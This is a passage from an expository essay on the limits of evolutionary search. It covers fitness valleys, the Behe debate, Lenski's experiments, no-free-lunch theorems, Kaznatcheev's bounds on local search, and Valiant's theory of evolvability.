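These formulas hold for large populations in which the first mutation arises less than once per generation. In a small population, the first mutation usually has to reach fixation by drift before the second arises. If it is neutral, this takes about 1/μ₀ generations, and the population must then wait for the second mutation.

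The table below gives the expected waits when each mutation has a rate of one in a billion and the pair brings a 10% advantage.

| Population | First mutation neutral | First mutation 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 billion generations | 1.8 billion generations |
| 1,000 | 1 billion generations | 2.2 trillion generations |
| 100 million | 1 million generations | 1 billion generations |

At one generation a day, a population of 100 million bacteria would acquire the pair of mutations in about 2,700 years if the first were neutral, and in 2.7 million years if it were 1% harmful. When the first mutation is harmful, the population of 1,000 does worst, because it is large enough for selection to stop that mutation from drifting to fixation but too small to contain many carriers in which the second could arise.

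Larger populations do not always have this advantage in nature. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* notes that species with larger effective populations tend to have lower mutation rates. The time to cross a valley depends on the product of two mutation rates, so if each rate falls in proportion as population size rises, a larger population takes more generations to cross. But larger populations usually have shorter generations, so the time in years can be the same.

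Ribosomal RNA provides good evidence that populations cross fitness valleys. This RNA folds into stems held together by matching letters, A with U and G with C. Changing an A–U pair to a G–C pair one mutation at a time creates a mismatch along the way, which weakens the stem. Yet different species often have different matching pairs at the same position. Some mutations change two letters at once, so not every switch has to go through a mismatch.

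### Flies, humans and malaria

Durrett and Schmidt (2008), in *Waiting for two mutations*, applied similar mathematics to binding sites, the short stretches of DNA where proteins attach to control nearby genes. One mutation disables an existing site, and a second creates a new site from a sequence with one wrong letter. Their basic model treats the first mutation as neutral. In fruit flies, with an effective population of 2.5 million, the pair first appears after about 4,300 years. If the completed pair has an advantage of only 0.01%, the wait for a pair that spreads to the whole population is about 400,000 years.

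For humans, with an effective population of 10,000, a pair of mutations chosen in advance takes about 162 million years to appear even once. This doesn't prove that human evolution could not have used such pairs, because if a thousand different pairs would each have been useful, the first of them would appear in about 162,000 years. The evolutionary biologist Joe Thornton makes the same objection to Behe in *The Blind Locksmith Continued*, arguing that a low probability of one particular outcome doesn't imply a low probability of every outcome. The objection depends on there being many useful pairs, which nobody has counted.

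The central example in Behe's book *The Edge of Evolution* (2007) is the malaria parasite's resistance to the drug chloroquine, which usually involves two particular changes in one protein. Behe estimated the odds of resistance arising at about one in 10^20 per parasite, based on the number of parasites and the ten or so times it had arisen. He concluded that humans would need 10^15 years to acquire something comparable. Durrett and Schmidt point out that this is about five million times longer than their own figure for humans. For a species with a million gene copies and mutation rates of one in a billion, their formula gives a wait of 31.6 million generations.

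Behe (2009), in *Waiting Longer for Two Mutations*, called their criticism "seriously flawed". The two estimates are indeed hard to compare, because his is based on resistance that had spread far enough for doctors to notice, while theirs is for the first appearance of a pair of mutations whose first member does no harm. If one of the malaria mutations is harmful by itself, resistance should be much rarer than their formula implies. Even then, Behe has no good reason to apply the odds for this protein to every adaptation that needs two mutations.

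### Digital organisms

In most natural cases the intermediate stages are long gone. In 2003 the microbiologist Richard Lenski, with Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami, studied evolution in computer programs so that they could record every mutation. The programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for processing time. The first program could only copy itself. Programs that evolved the ability to perform any of nine logical operations on numbers earned extra processing time and so reproduced faster.

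The hardest operation, EQU, compares two numbers digit by digit and marks where they agree. The programs had only one built-in logical instruction, NAND, and EQU requires at least five uses of it, with the results passed correctly from one to the next. A program that performed most of those steps but not all got no reward for EQU.

In an experiment with self-copying computer programs, nearly half of the 50 populations evolved EQU, a logic operation that checks whether two inputs match bit by bit, when simpler operations were also rewarded. No population evolved it when only EQU was rewarded. Different populations reached EQU by different routes, and no particular simpler operation was essential. The first program to perform EQU typically differed from its parent by one or two mutations, but it also relied on many earlier mutations that had spread for other reasons. Some of these had been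 harmful when they appeared. In one lineage, a mutation cut fitness by more than half, and the next mutation produced EQU but would not have done so without the harmful one.

The experimenters supplied the intermediate rewards, as critics point out, so the experiment can't show how often such rewards occur in nature. It does show that when simpler functions are rewarded, selection can build a function with many interdependent steps without anyone planning how to combine the simpler ones. It also shows that the search does badly without those rewards.

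### Citrate in the long-term evolution experiment

Lenski also directs an experiment on living bacteria, which he describes in *What is adaptation by natural selection* (Lenski, 2017). He started twelve populations of *E. coli* in 1988 from two strains that differed only by a neutral marker. The bacteria reproduce asexually, and all new variation comes from mutation. They live in flasks where glucose limits their growth. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each population to fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold before the glucose runs out. This growth takes about 6.7 generations, because the population doubles in each one. The researchers regularly freeze samples, which they can later revive to compare with their descendants or to restart evolution from an earlier point.

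The medium also contains citrate, a possible food that *E. coli* cannot normally take up when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to grow on it. The other eleven had not done so after 66,000 generations, although billions of mutations had occurred in each.

*E. coli* already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. A duplication then put a copy of the gene next to DNA that switches genes on in oxygen. This let the bacteria use citrate, but only weakly. Further mutations made growth on citrate efficient, and one of these gave its carriers a large enough advantage to take over much of the population.

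In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested whether the delay was simply a wait for one very rare mutation. If so, bacteria from any point in the population's history should have had the same small chance of evolving citrate use. They restarted evolution from frozen samples of different ages. No citrate users appeared among trillions of cells descended from the ancestor or from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations, but they appeared repeatedly among descendants of later samples. Some earlier mutation had evidently made the ability easier to evolve or more useful once it appeared.

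In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich evolved citrate-using bacteria much faster, in some cases within a few dozen generations, by selecting directly for growth on citrate and giving the bacteria much longer to use it before each transfer. Their strains had changes in the same two transport genes that had mattered in Lenski's population. Citrate use was therefore easier to evolve than it had seemed when it took 31,000 generations. In the original flasks, a bacterium that could use citrate slightly gained little over one that was good at using glucose, and each daily transfer cut short the time it had to benefit. Direct selection gave an advantage even to poor citrate users, which were the intermediate stage.

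### An eye in small steps

The eye is the traditional example of an organ that seems useless until it is complete. In 1994 Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated how long its optical parts might take to evolve. Their sequence starts with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a layer of dark pigment. The patch sinks into a cup, which lets the animal tell roughly where light is coming from. The opening narrows, which sharpens the image. Part of the transparent material then becomes denser, bends the light and gradually turns into a lens. Nilsson and Pelger calculated that visual sharpness could improve throughout this sequence.

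They divided the sequence into 1% changes in quantities such as length, width or protein concentration, and counted 1,829 of them. Multiplied together, these amount to 1.01^1829, or an increase of about 80 million times. They then assumed that individuals differ in each trait by about 1%, that half of this variation is heritable, and that selection is weak enough to shift the average by only 0.005% per generation. The number of generations needed is

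$$\frac{\ln(1.01^{1829})}{\ln(1.00005)} \approx 364{,}000$$

For a small animal that breeds once a year, that is 364,000 years, a short time in the history of animals.

Nilsson and Pelger's work is a calculation along a path they laid out in advance, although people often describe it as a computer simulation of evolution. They made cautious assumptions about the strength of selection but less cautious ones about variation, since they assumed that mutation always supplies heritable differences in the right traits. The calculation also starts with working light-sensitive cells and leaves out the nerves and brain needed to interpret a sharper image. It gives good reason to reject the claim that half an eye is useless, but it doesn't estimate the time needed to evolve vision as a whole.

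### What stays out of reach

The formulas for crossing valleys also indicate what blind search cannot build. A structure might need three mutations and provide no benefit until all three are present. If the first two are neutral, the expected wait in the earlier example's population of 100 million is about 100 million generations, compared with one million for a structure that needs only two mutations. This estimate requires the first two mutations to be almost exactly neutral, since a disadvantage of even one in a million would slow the process. If each intermediate is 1% less fit than the original, the wait is 10^16 generations. At one generation a day, that is about 2,000 times the age of the universe.

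In this example, each additional harmful step makes the wait ten million times longer. A structure is therefore effectively unreachable if every route to it crosses several harmful stages in a row and no duplication or rearrangement can skip them. The number of parts matters much less. A structure with a hundred parts may evolve if each addition helps or does no harm, while one that needs only four simultaneous changes may never appear.

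This is also why it is hard to tell, by examining a structure, that no blind process could have built it. Behe's test shows that the finished system needs each of its parts. Ruling out a blind process would require knowing what those parts could do in other combinations, in other environments and in extinct ancestors.

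## What mathematics proves about the limits of local search

Biologists can rarely list every route to a particular structure, but mathematicians can prove how a search will perform on whole classes of fitness landscape. They usually ask how the number of trials grows with n, the number of letters or genes. A search that needs n² trials takes four times as long when n doubles, whereas one that needs 2^n trials takes twice as long each time n increases by one. Computer scientists call the n² kind of growth polynomial and the 2^n kind exponential, and they regard exponential searches as hopeless for all but small problems.

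### No free lunch

No search method performs better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved several versions of this result in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Here, a problem is any assignment of scores to candidates, and a search method is any rule that picks the next candidate based on the scores so far.

Culberson's *On the Futility of Blind Search* gives a short proof that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. In the proof, an adversary makes up a random score whenever the searcher submits a new candidate, so the searcher's choices have no effect on how soon a high score turns up. This procedure generates every possible problem with equal probability, so an average over the adversary's answers is an average over all problems.

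Four different scores can be assigned to four candidates in 24 ways. Across those 24 problems, every method that never repeats a candidate finds the best one after 2.5 tests on average. A method that always moves downhill therefore does as well on average as one that always moves uphill, and any advantage a method has on some problems is offset by an equal disadvantage on the rest. If every 100-bit string has a different score, a method that tests a trillion strings finds the best one on fewer than one in 10^18 of the possible problems.

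The mathematician William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design, used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue against evolution in his book *No Free Lunch* (2002). He argued that if blind search does no better on average than guessing, it can't explain the complexity of life unless someone matched the landscape to the search. According to Wikipedia's *No-free-lunch theorem*, Wolpert replied that Dembski had misapplied the theorems and called his treatment of them "written in jello".

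The mathematician Olle Häggström explained in 2007 that the argument fails because averaging over all problems amounts to assuming that each genotype's fitness is a separate random draw. A child with one mutation would then be no closer to its parent in fitness than a random string of DNA. Nearly all random strings are useless, so nearly every mutation would be fatal. In reality, most changes to a single amino acid barely alter a protein's performance. And when Li and Zhang shuffled the fitness values for dihydrofolate reductase, the resulting landscape had far more peaks than the measured one.

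Dembski also argues that a helpful landscape itself needs explaining. Ordinary physics explains much of it. If a mutation replaces one amino acid in a protein of 300, the other 299 still attract and repel one another much as before, so the protein usually behaves similarly. Why physics has this regularity is a further question, but it is no particular objection to natural selection, because an engineer's trial and error depends on the same regularity.

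The no-free-lunch theorems refute the idea that evolution is a good method for every problem. Culberson points out that the existence of life is no evidence for that idea, and that ordinary complexity theory restricts evolutionary algorithms far more than these theorems do. Almost all the problems in Wolpert and Macready's average are pure noise, so results about narrower classes of problem are more informative about what evolution can do.

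### The same string with different rewards

Take a string of 100 bits with one correct setting for each. A simple evolutionary algorithm copies the string, flips each bit with a probability of 1 in 100, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original. The number of trials it needs depends on how the score rewards partial success:

| What raises the score | Trials needed to get all 100 bits right |
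|---|---|
| Each correct bit | About 1,250 |
| Each block of ten bits, once all ten are correct | Tens of thousands |
| Only the complete string | About 10^30 |

The figure of 1,250 follows from a short calculation. When k of the n bits are wrong, the chance that a copy corrects exactly one of them and leaves everything else alone is about k/(en), where e is 2.718. The average wait for the next improvement is therefore en/k trials. Adding up these waits gives approximately

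$$e\,n\ln n$$

If only the fully correct 100-bit string earns any score, a string with 99 correct bits scores the same as one with none, so nothing guides the algorithm through the 2^100 possibilities. At a billion trials a second, the search would take thousands of times the age of the universe.

The blocks of ten show how much difference a few intermediate rewards make. The algorithm still has to complete each block by chance, but a block has only 1,024 possible settings, and selection preserves each block once it is complete. Rewards for simpler functions made the same kind of difference to the evolution of EQU in Lenski's computer programs.

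### Long searches over flat ground

The complete 100-bit string is a single target, whereas many different DNA sequences can do the same job. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) asked whether having many acceptable sequences makes the search feasible. They modelled an asexual population in which mutations arise and spread one at a time. Among sequences that differ from an ideal sequence at no more than a certain fraction of positions, fitness can rise all the way to the ideal. The sequences around this group all have the same fitness, so a population has to reach the group by drift.

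If a mountain consists of all the sequences of a 1,000-letter gene with at least half their letters right, it contains about 10^538 sequences. But a random sequence has only about a quarter of its letters right, and its chance of being on the mountain is around one in 10^64.

Drift also tends to carry a population away from the mountain. When the population is just short of the foot, with almost half of its letters right, about half of all mutations make a correct letter wrong. The other half change a wrong letter, but only one in three of those makes it right. A mutation is therefore about three times as likely to take the population further away as to bring it closer. The two tendencies balance only when a quarter of the letters are right. Unless the mountain extends that far from its centre, the average time to find it grows exponentially with the length of the gene.

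Searching in parallel doesn't solve this problem if the populations start far from the mountain. In the example, if 10^30 populations shared 10^64 trials, each would still have to make 10^34. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that recombination can shorten the search by at most a factor proportional to the length of the gene, which is also far too little. They found that search time grows exponentially with the gene's length even when many mountains are scattered at random through the space.

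Chatterjee and colleagues' solution, which they call a regeneration process, is to keep restarting from a sequence that is already close to the target. Suppose a copy of an existing gene is two mutations away from a useful new one. The chance that the next two mutations are the right ones is 2/3,000 × 1/3,000, or one in 4.5 million. Most copies will miss and drift away, perhaps for good, so the average time for a single copy to reach the target still grows exponentially with the gene's length. But if gene duplication keeps producing new copies, a few million attempts will usually be enough. For a gene twice as long, the chance is about one in 18 million, so the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially. The process can continue because selection preserves the original gene for its existing function, so there is always a source of new copies.

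The exponential result depends heavily on a flat fitness landscape. When Hayashi and colleagues put a random chain of amino acids into a viral protein, selection could improve it from the start, so that chain was not on a flat part of the landscape. Only the letters that affect the function count towards the relevant length. A binding site of eight letters has only 65,536 versions, however long the surrounding DNA is. Chatterjee and colleagues accept that some functions may be common enough to find in a large pool of random sequences, as David Bartel and Jack Szostak did with an RNA enzyme, but they doubt that this works for long sequences. Their theorem is good evidence that drift alone cannot find a long and highly specific sequence from a distant start, but it doesn't show that any real gene had to arise that way.

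### Uphill paths that are too long

A population can have a beneficial mutation available at every step and still take far too long to reach a peak. Here is a landscape for three genes, each with two versions, 0 and 1:

| Genotype | 000 | 001 | 011 | 010 | 110 | 111 | 101 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The only peak, 100, is a single mutation away from 000. But a population that starts at 000 and always takes the smallest improvement available passes through all eight genotypes to reach it. The same pattern with 60 genes gives an uphill path of more than 10^18 steps. The pattern is a version of a construction that Victor Klee and George Minty devised in 1972 to show how slow a standard method of optimisation can be.

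This example alone isn't very worrying, because nothing forces a population to take such tiny steps. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, adapted a stronger result from the theory of optimisation. In a landscape with n genes, a single peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis, every genotype has an uphill path to the peak of at most n steps. But on some of these landscapes, a population that adopts a random beneficial mutation at each step takes on the order of e^(∛n) steps to reach the peak. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 22,000 steps for 1,000 genes and 10^43 for a million.

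Kaznatcheev also studied the NK model. He proved that, even when each position interacts with only two others (K = 2), some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to any peak is exponentially long. From those starting points, no rule for choosing among beneficial mutations can reach a peak quickly.

A related theorem shows that finding a local peak in the NK model with K = 2 is as hard as any problem in PLS, the class of searches for a solution that no small change would improve. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every problem in this class. If they are right, no evolutionary process can quickly find a local peak on every such landscape, even one that adds sex, drift and multiple mutations to simple climbing. Wright worried that selection would leave a species on a low peak, but he assumed that the species would reach a peak.

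### Which interactions make a search slow

The pattern of interactions between genes affects how long an uphill search can take. If there are n genes and no gene's effect depends on any other, every uphill path has at most n steps. If genes interact only in pairs, and the pairs form a tree with no loops, the longest possible path has n(n + 1)/2 steps, or 5,050 for 100 genes. But in networks that aren't much more complicated, the number of steps can grow exponentially with n.

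In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) built a network from a chain of small units, each containing eight genes. Six of the genes pass changes along the chain, and the other two control the process. The number of changes roughly doubles from one unit to the next. If it doubles at every link, forty links multiply it by about a trillion. From a particular starting genotype, every uphill path takes exponentially many steps.

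"Pathwidth three" in the title means one can arrange the genes in a sequence of overlapping groups of at most four. Every interaction must fall within some group, and each gene must appear only in consecutive groups. Earlier examples of this kind needed groups of at least five. Kaznatcheev and Volgering conjecture that no such example exists with groups of at most three.

A program given a list of which genes interact can solve the same problem easily. Four genes with two versions each have only 16 combinations. The program works along the sequence of groups and, for each combination in the current group, records the best way to set all the genes it has already passed. At the end it has found the highest peak in the landscape, and the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of groups. Without this foresight, a search that makes one change at a time and never accepts a loss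 cannot solve the problem, however cleverly it chooses among the available improvements.

Other kinds of network guarantee a fast search. Kaznatcheev (2026), in *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter for efficient local search*, considers n genes of which k are hubs, while the rest interact only with hubs. Once the hubs are fixed, each remaining gene has a best version regardless of the others, as each letter does in Dawkins's weasel program. The hubs have only 2^k possible settings, and the search can make only a limited amount of progress under each. A search that adopts random improvements therefore takes, on average, at most

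$$2^k\, n\,(n-k)$$

steps to reach a peak. With 1,000 genes and five hubs, this is about 32 million. The bound for a search that always takes the largest improvement is about one million. With 50 hubs, however, there are landscapes where even the shortest uphill path from some starting point has more than 10^16 steps.

Many local search methods are also fast if the genes can be ordered so that the best version of each depends only on earlier genes. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024), in *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, call these landscapes conditionally smooth. Suppose a population with n genes adopts a random improvement at each step. The earliest gene that is still wrong has a fixed best version, because every gene it depends on is already right. Each step has at least a 1 in n chance of correcting that gene, and afterwards any mutation of it would be harmful.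 The climb therefore takes at most about n² steps on average.

Taking the largest improvement at every step is not always the fastest way to climb these landscapes, and it can require exponentially many steps even though there is only one peak. The search may keep adjusting genes late in the order, whose best versions change whenever an earlier gene is corrected. In the three-gene example, however, taking the largest improvement leads straight to the peak.

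### Whether nature contains hard landscapes

These proofs of slowness concern the worst case. They show that hard landscapes exist mathematically, but natural ones may still be easy. In 2013 Kaznatcheev wrote that "we know almost nothing about the structure of fitness landscapes". The largest complete landscape anyone had measured then had six positions. Later experiments have been much bigger, but even the 262,144 combinations of nine DNA letters are too few to show how the length of a climb grows with hundreds of interacting genes.

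The immune system's antibody-producing cells adapt rapidly but may not reach a peak. During an infection, their antibody genes mutate and selection favours the cells that bind the pathogen best. Adaptation typically stops within days, after six to eight changes in the DNA. Kaznatcheev notes that nobody had tested all the neighbouring sequences to confirm that these cells were on a peak. Further improvements may have been too small to spread before the infection ended. The antibody genes also mutate about a million times faster than normal, so they are a poor guide to other genes.

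Kaznatcheev recognises that goose bumps, wisdom teeth and other apparent leftovers in the human body are likewise weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, that our species has never reached a peak. We could be on a peak and still have wisdom teeth if no single mutation can remove one without causing some other harm. Environments also change, so a population may fail to reach a peak because the peak has moved.

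If hard landscapes are common in nature, a species could go on improving indefinitely even in a constant environment. Exponentially long paths limit how soon improvement can end, but their length is a poor guide to how much fitness a population gains in the meantime.

### What an overall score leaves out

Selection also uses very little information. An animal may face thousands of different situations in its life, but selection depends only on how many offspring it leaves, with no record of which responses helped. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) builds a mathematical theory around this restriction.

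In his model, an organism has to respond to conditions described by n variables, each on or off. The variables might show which proteins are present in a cell, and the response might be whether to make another one. An ideal function f gives the best response to every combination x, and the organism's actual rule is r. Both take the value +1 for on and −1 for off. If D(x) is how often the combination x occurs, the performance of the rule is

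$$\mathrm{Perf}(r) = \sum_x f(x)\,r(x)\,D(x)$$

A rule's performance is 1 if it is always right, 0 if it is right half the time, and −1 if it is always wrong. Each generation, mutation produces a limited number of altered rules, and selection compares their average performance over a limited number of experiences. If some do noticeably better than the current rule, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a rule that does about equally well takes over.

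A class of ideal functions is evolvable in Valiant's sense if this process reliably gets as close as desired to any function in the class, from any starting rule. The numbers of generations, variants and experiences can grow at most polynomially with n and the accuracy required.

Valiant proved that simple conjunctions, such as "on when A, B and C are all on", are evolvable in his sense if every combination of conditions is equally common. Mutations add a condition, remove one, or swap one for another. If the ideal rule requires A, B and C, these are some of the steps towards it:

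| The organism's rule | How often it is right | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 1/8 | −0.75 |
| On when D is on | 1/2 | 0 |
| On when A is on | 5/8 | 0.25 |
| On when A and B are on | 7/8 | 0.75 |
| On when A, B and C are on | Always | 1 |

A rule that is always on responds far too often, so adding condition D improves it by making it respond less, even though D is irrelevant to the ideal response. A later mutation can replace D with A, a correct condition. The organism can therefore improve before its rule contains any correct condition.

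Parity functions are very different. An odd parity function is on when an odd number of the variables in a particular group are on. If an organism computes odd parity but has the group wrong by one variable, it is right exactly half the time, because switching that variable changes either its answer or the correct one, but not both. Agreements and disagreements cancel out, so every wrong group scores zero, including those that are almost correct.

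Using a different kind of rule doesn't help either. When all combinations are equally common, the squares of any rule's performance against all 2^n parity functions add up to 1. So if selection can detect only a performance of 0.001 or more, a single rule can be detectably better than chance on at most a million of the 10^30 possible parity functions of 100 variables. A theorem in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) implies that a search with this precision needs more than 6 × 10^23 tests.

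Yet parity is easy to learn from individual cases. Each case gives an equation about which variables belong to the group, and a computer can usually solve the equations with slightly more than 100 random cases. The organism's experiences contain the information about the group, but reducing them to an overall score removes it.

Valiant admits that parity functions may seem biologically unnatural, and says his theory predicts this. But the limit applies only to parity functions of large groups of unknown variables. The EQU operation that Lenski's programs evolved is a parity function of two bits at each position. A set of 100 variables has only 4,950 possible pairs, so a search can try them all.

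He proposes that real evolution proceeds through a series of easy targets, each made possible by the environment and the results of earlier stages. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the model which targets arose in nature or in what order.

### How general Valiant's limits are

In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that a class of functions is evolvable in Valiant's sense exactly when a computer can learn it from correlational statistical queries. In each query, the computer proposes a function and receives its approximate correlation with the ideal one. Evolution can do no more than such a learner because performance in Valiant's model is itself a correlation with the ideal function. Feldman proved the converse by designing a system of mutations that can carry out any learning method of this type. But Valiant's definition lets mutation be any efficient randomised computation, and there is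 no reason to expect that DNA copying errors could carry out an elaborate learning program, so the equivalence is more useful as a limit on evolution than as a description of it.

*Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) describes the classes of functions known to be evolvable as quite limited. Even conjunctions are not evolvable if the process has to work no matter how often each combination of conditions occurs. Kanade adds that, if certain standard learning problems are as hard as computer scientists believe, a modest population could evolve some functions in a reasonable number of generations only if computing the right mutations could take unlimited time.

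Valiant's basic model measures performance only by whether answers are right or wrong. Feldman showed that more functions become evolvable under some measures that also depend on how far an answer is from the ideal. Parity is still not evolvable under these measures.

Recombination can make evolution faster in this model. As Reyzin explains, Kanade showed that a population with recombination can imitate many computers making queries at the same time and sharing the answers. If the computers need T rounds of queries, the population needs on the order of T(log n)² generations for a fixed level of accuracy. But a single computer could make the same queries one after another, so recombination saves time but doesn't make parity evolvable.

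Gradient descent largely shares the parity limit. Each step depends on averages over many examples, and Reyzin points out that a program can estimate such averages with statistical queries, which are slightly more general than correlational ones. The lower bound for parity applies to both kinds of query. Gradient descent receives a separate number for every parameter, whereas selection has only an overall score. But for a large parity function with uniformly random inputs, each of those numbers barely depends on which group is correct, so at limited precision the gradient contains almost no information about the answer.

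If the frequency of each input is known in advance, a computer can efficiently learn from correlational queries anything it can efficiently learn from statistical ones. In that setting, evolution in Valiant's sense can learn every class of functions that gradient descent based on averages can learn, although gradient descent may be far quicker. If the method has to work for every possible distribution of inputs, a computer can still use statistical queries to learn weighted votes, in which each variable counts for or against a response and the total has to pass a threshold. It cannot learn them from correlational queries, so evolution in Valiant's sense cannot learn them either.

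The proof doesn't fully cover the usual way of training neural networks, stochastic gradient descent. This method calculates each step from a small batch of examples, so its steps can depend on details that an average over all examples would hide. Reyzin notes that the method is technically not a statistical-query method, although a version with added noise is. The parity limit therefore applies to the noisy version and to gradients averaged over many examples, but not necessarily to every training run on small batches.

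## Whether a blind search can improve its own searching

Kaznatcheev proved that a population can keep improving for an extremely long time in an environment that never changes. The best test of whether real organisms do so is Lenski's experiment with *E. coli*, in which twelve populations have lived in the same glucose medium since 1988. Their progress has slowed greatly but not stopped. Selection might also improve the search itself, by making a lineage's mutations more likely to help.

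### Diminishing returns without a visible ceiling

To measure fitness in this experiment, researchers grow an evolved population together with a competitor and divide one growth rate by the other. A value of 1.5 against the ancestor means that the evolved bacteria grow 50% faster. Two equations fit the results from the first 50,000 generations fairly well. If t is the number of generations, they are

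$$w = 1 + \frac{0.7007\,t}{t + 4431} \qquad \text{and} \qquad w = (1 + 0.00515\,t)^{0.095}$$

The equation on the left has a ceiling of 1.7007. The one on the right is a power law, which has no ceiling but grows more and more slowly. It rises by 46% over the first 10,000 generations, by 7% over the next 10,000, and by 1.7% between generations 50,000 and 60,000.

In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), Lenski, Wiser and colleagues checked both equations against 10,000 further generations. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, since the standard test no longer worked for the other three. Average fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The power law predicted 3.9%, and the equation with a ceiling predicted 1.3%.

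This is good evidence against a ceiling as low as 1.7, but a curve with a much higher ceiling might fit just as well. The gains were 2.4% in the first half of this period and 2.7% in the second, so they showed no sign of shrinking. But the power law predicts a slowdown of only 0.4 percentage points, and differences among nine populations could easily hide a change that small.

Lenski and colleagues describe a mathematical model in which two familiar processes are enough to produce a power law. Beneficial mutations compete with one another, and each gives a smaller advantage to bacteria that are already fitter. The bacteria's environment may also change, even though the medium stays the same. Distinct lineages came to coexist in three quarters of the populations, so some of the later gains may be adaptations to other bacteria in the flask.

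The shape of the curve also depends on how one defines fitness. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, compare two common definitions. Lenski's group divides one strain's growth by the other's, which gives an advantage per generation. Other groups subtract one from the other, which gives an advantage per cycle of growth. Suppose one mutant doubles 7.2 times in a day while its competitor doubles 6 times. A second, more wasteful mutant leaves less sugar for both strains, so it doubles 5 times and its competitor 4. The wasteful mutant is fitter by the ratio (1.25 against 1.2) but less fit by the difference (1 doubling against 1.2).

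This matters when the evolved bacteria are much fitter than the ancestor. In an even mixture that grows a hundredfold, a rise in the ratio from 1.35 to 1.70 doubles the advantage per generation but increases the advantage per day by only about 60%, because the fitter strain uses up the sugar sooner and its competitor goes through fewer generations. Returns would therefore diminish faster if measured per day. The choice matters less for the gains after generation 40,000, because the researchers measured those against a strain of similar fitness.

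Fitness gains also slow down in yeast experiments, but how easily a lineage improves can depend on its history. N’Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, followed ten populations of fission yeast for 10,000 generations in conditions where budding yeast had already evolved for as long. All ten became fitter, but they gained less than the budding yeast had. The fission yeast started out much less fit, so diminishing returns alone would predict larger gains. N’Guessan and colleagues suggest that budding yeast had more ways of coping with low oxygen because its ancestors had lived without oxygen. Its ancestors had also duplicated their whole genome, which may have left more genes that could change or fail without killing the cell.

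### More mutations

Biologists use "evolvability" more loosely than Valiant does, to mean the capacity to produce useful heritable variation. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, trace the question of whether evolvability can itself evolve to Dawkins, who thought that certain features might "open the floodgates to future evolution." Wagner (2022) noted that, despite decades of speculation, there was still little experimental evidence that selection had favoured evolvability.

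The simplest way to produce more variation is to copy DNA less accurately. Half of Lenski's populations became mutators, strains with a greatly increased mutation rate, because of defects in DNA repair. Most of the extra mutations are useless or harmful. But a repair defect can spread along with a beneficial mutation it helped cause, because a bacterium that copies itself passes on both. In a sexual species, recombination would soon separate them.

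*E. coli* mutators, which have unusually high mutation rates, tend to adapt faster, according to *Idiosyncratic Purifying Selection on Metabolic Enzymes in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, but the benefit can be modest. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the three mutator populations that Lenski and colleagues tested gained 5.9% in fitness on average, compared with 4.7% for the other six. With so few populations, this difference could be due to chance. Mutators probably lose many of their extra mutations because mutations compete with one another.

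Mutator populations can later evolve lower mutation rates. The LTEE, the experiment's website, explains why this probably happens in stages. If a strain mutates a hundred times faster than its ancestor, halving the rate removes half of the harm from mutations, and the strain still produces 50 times as many beneficial mutations as it would at the ancestral rate.

A mutator tries more changes, but each change is no more likely to help. Lineages can also differ in how many improvements remain open to them, because a mutation may make later ones more or less useful. Akst's *Evolvability, observed* reports that the most successful strains in Lenski's experiment were the ones with the most potential for further adaptation. This potential could matter as much as the adaptations a strain already had, but a strain benefits from it only if it survives long enough to acquire the later mutations.

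### A switch made of repeated DNA

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) made lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* compete over their ability to change. One type produces cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of its broth, where there is more oxygen. Once a mat exists, mutants that produce no cellulose can live in it without helping to build it. When these mutants grow on their own, they use up the oxygen in the broth, which gives mat-builders an advantage again.

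Each round started with bacteria of one type. After three or six days, depending on the type, the researchers looked for mutants of the opposite type and used one of them to start the next round. A lineage therefore had to produce the change by a new mutation each round. If it failed, it went extinct, and a randomly chosen surviving lineage took its place.

The researchers ran four groups of eight lineages. One group died out, and two became mutators, with mutation rates about 300 and 350 times the original across the whole genome. In the fourth group, a lineage evolved a genetic switch.

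The switch is the seven-letter sequence GGTGCCC, near the start of a gene that normally keeps cellulose production off. Because cells read genes in triplets, an extra copy of the sequence garbles the rest of the gene, and cellulose production turns on. Losing the extra copy repairs the gene, and so does gaining two more, because 21 extra letters make seven complete triplets. Repeated sequences are prone to gaining or losing copies because the two strands of DNA can slip and pair up at the wrong copy. With six copies in a row, these errors were more than 10,000 times as frequent as in the original bacteria, while the mutation rate elsewhere in the genome had not increased.

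The switch evolved through mutations that were useful when they occurred. Each of the 24 mutations in and around the gene produced the type that conditions favoured at the time. Some weakened the gene's protein, and others compensated by making the cell read the gene more often, eventually about 30 times as often as before. Frequent reading can make DNA more likely to mutate, and this seems to have made the first duplication of the seven letters more likely. Lineages with that duplication were about five times as likely to survive the next round as lineages that had reached the same state by any other mutation.

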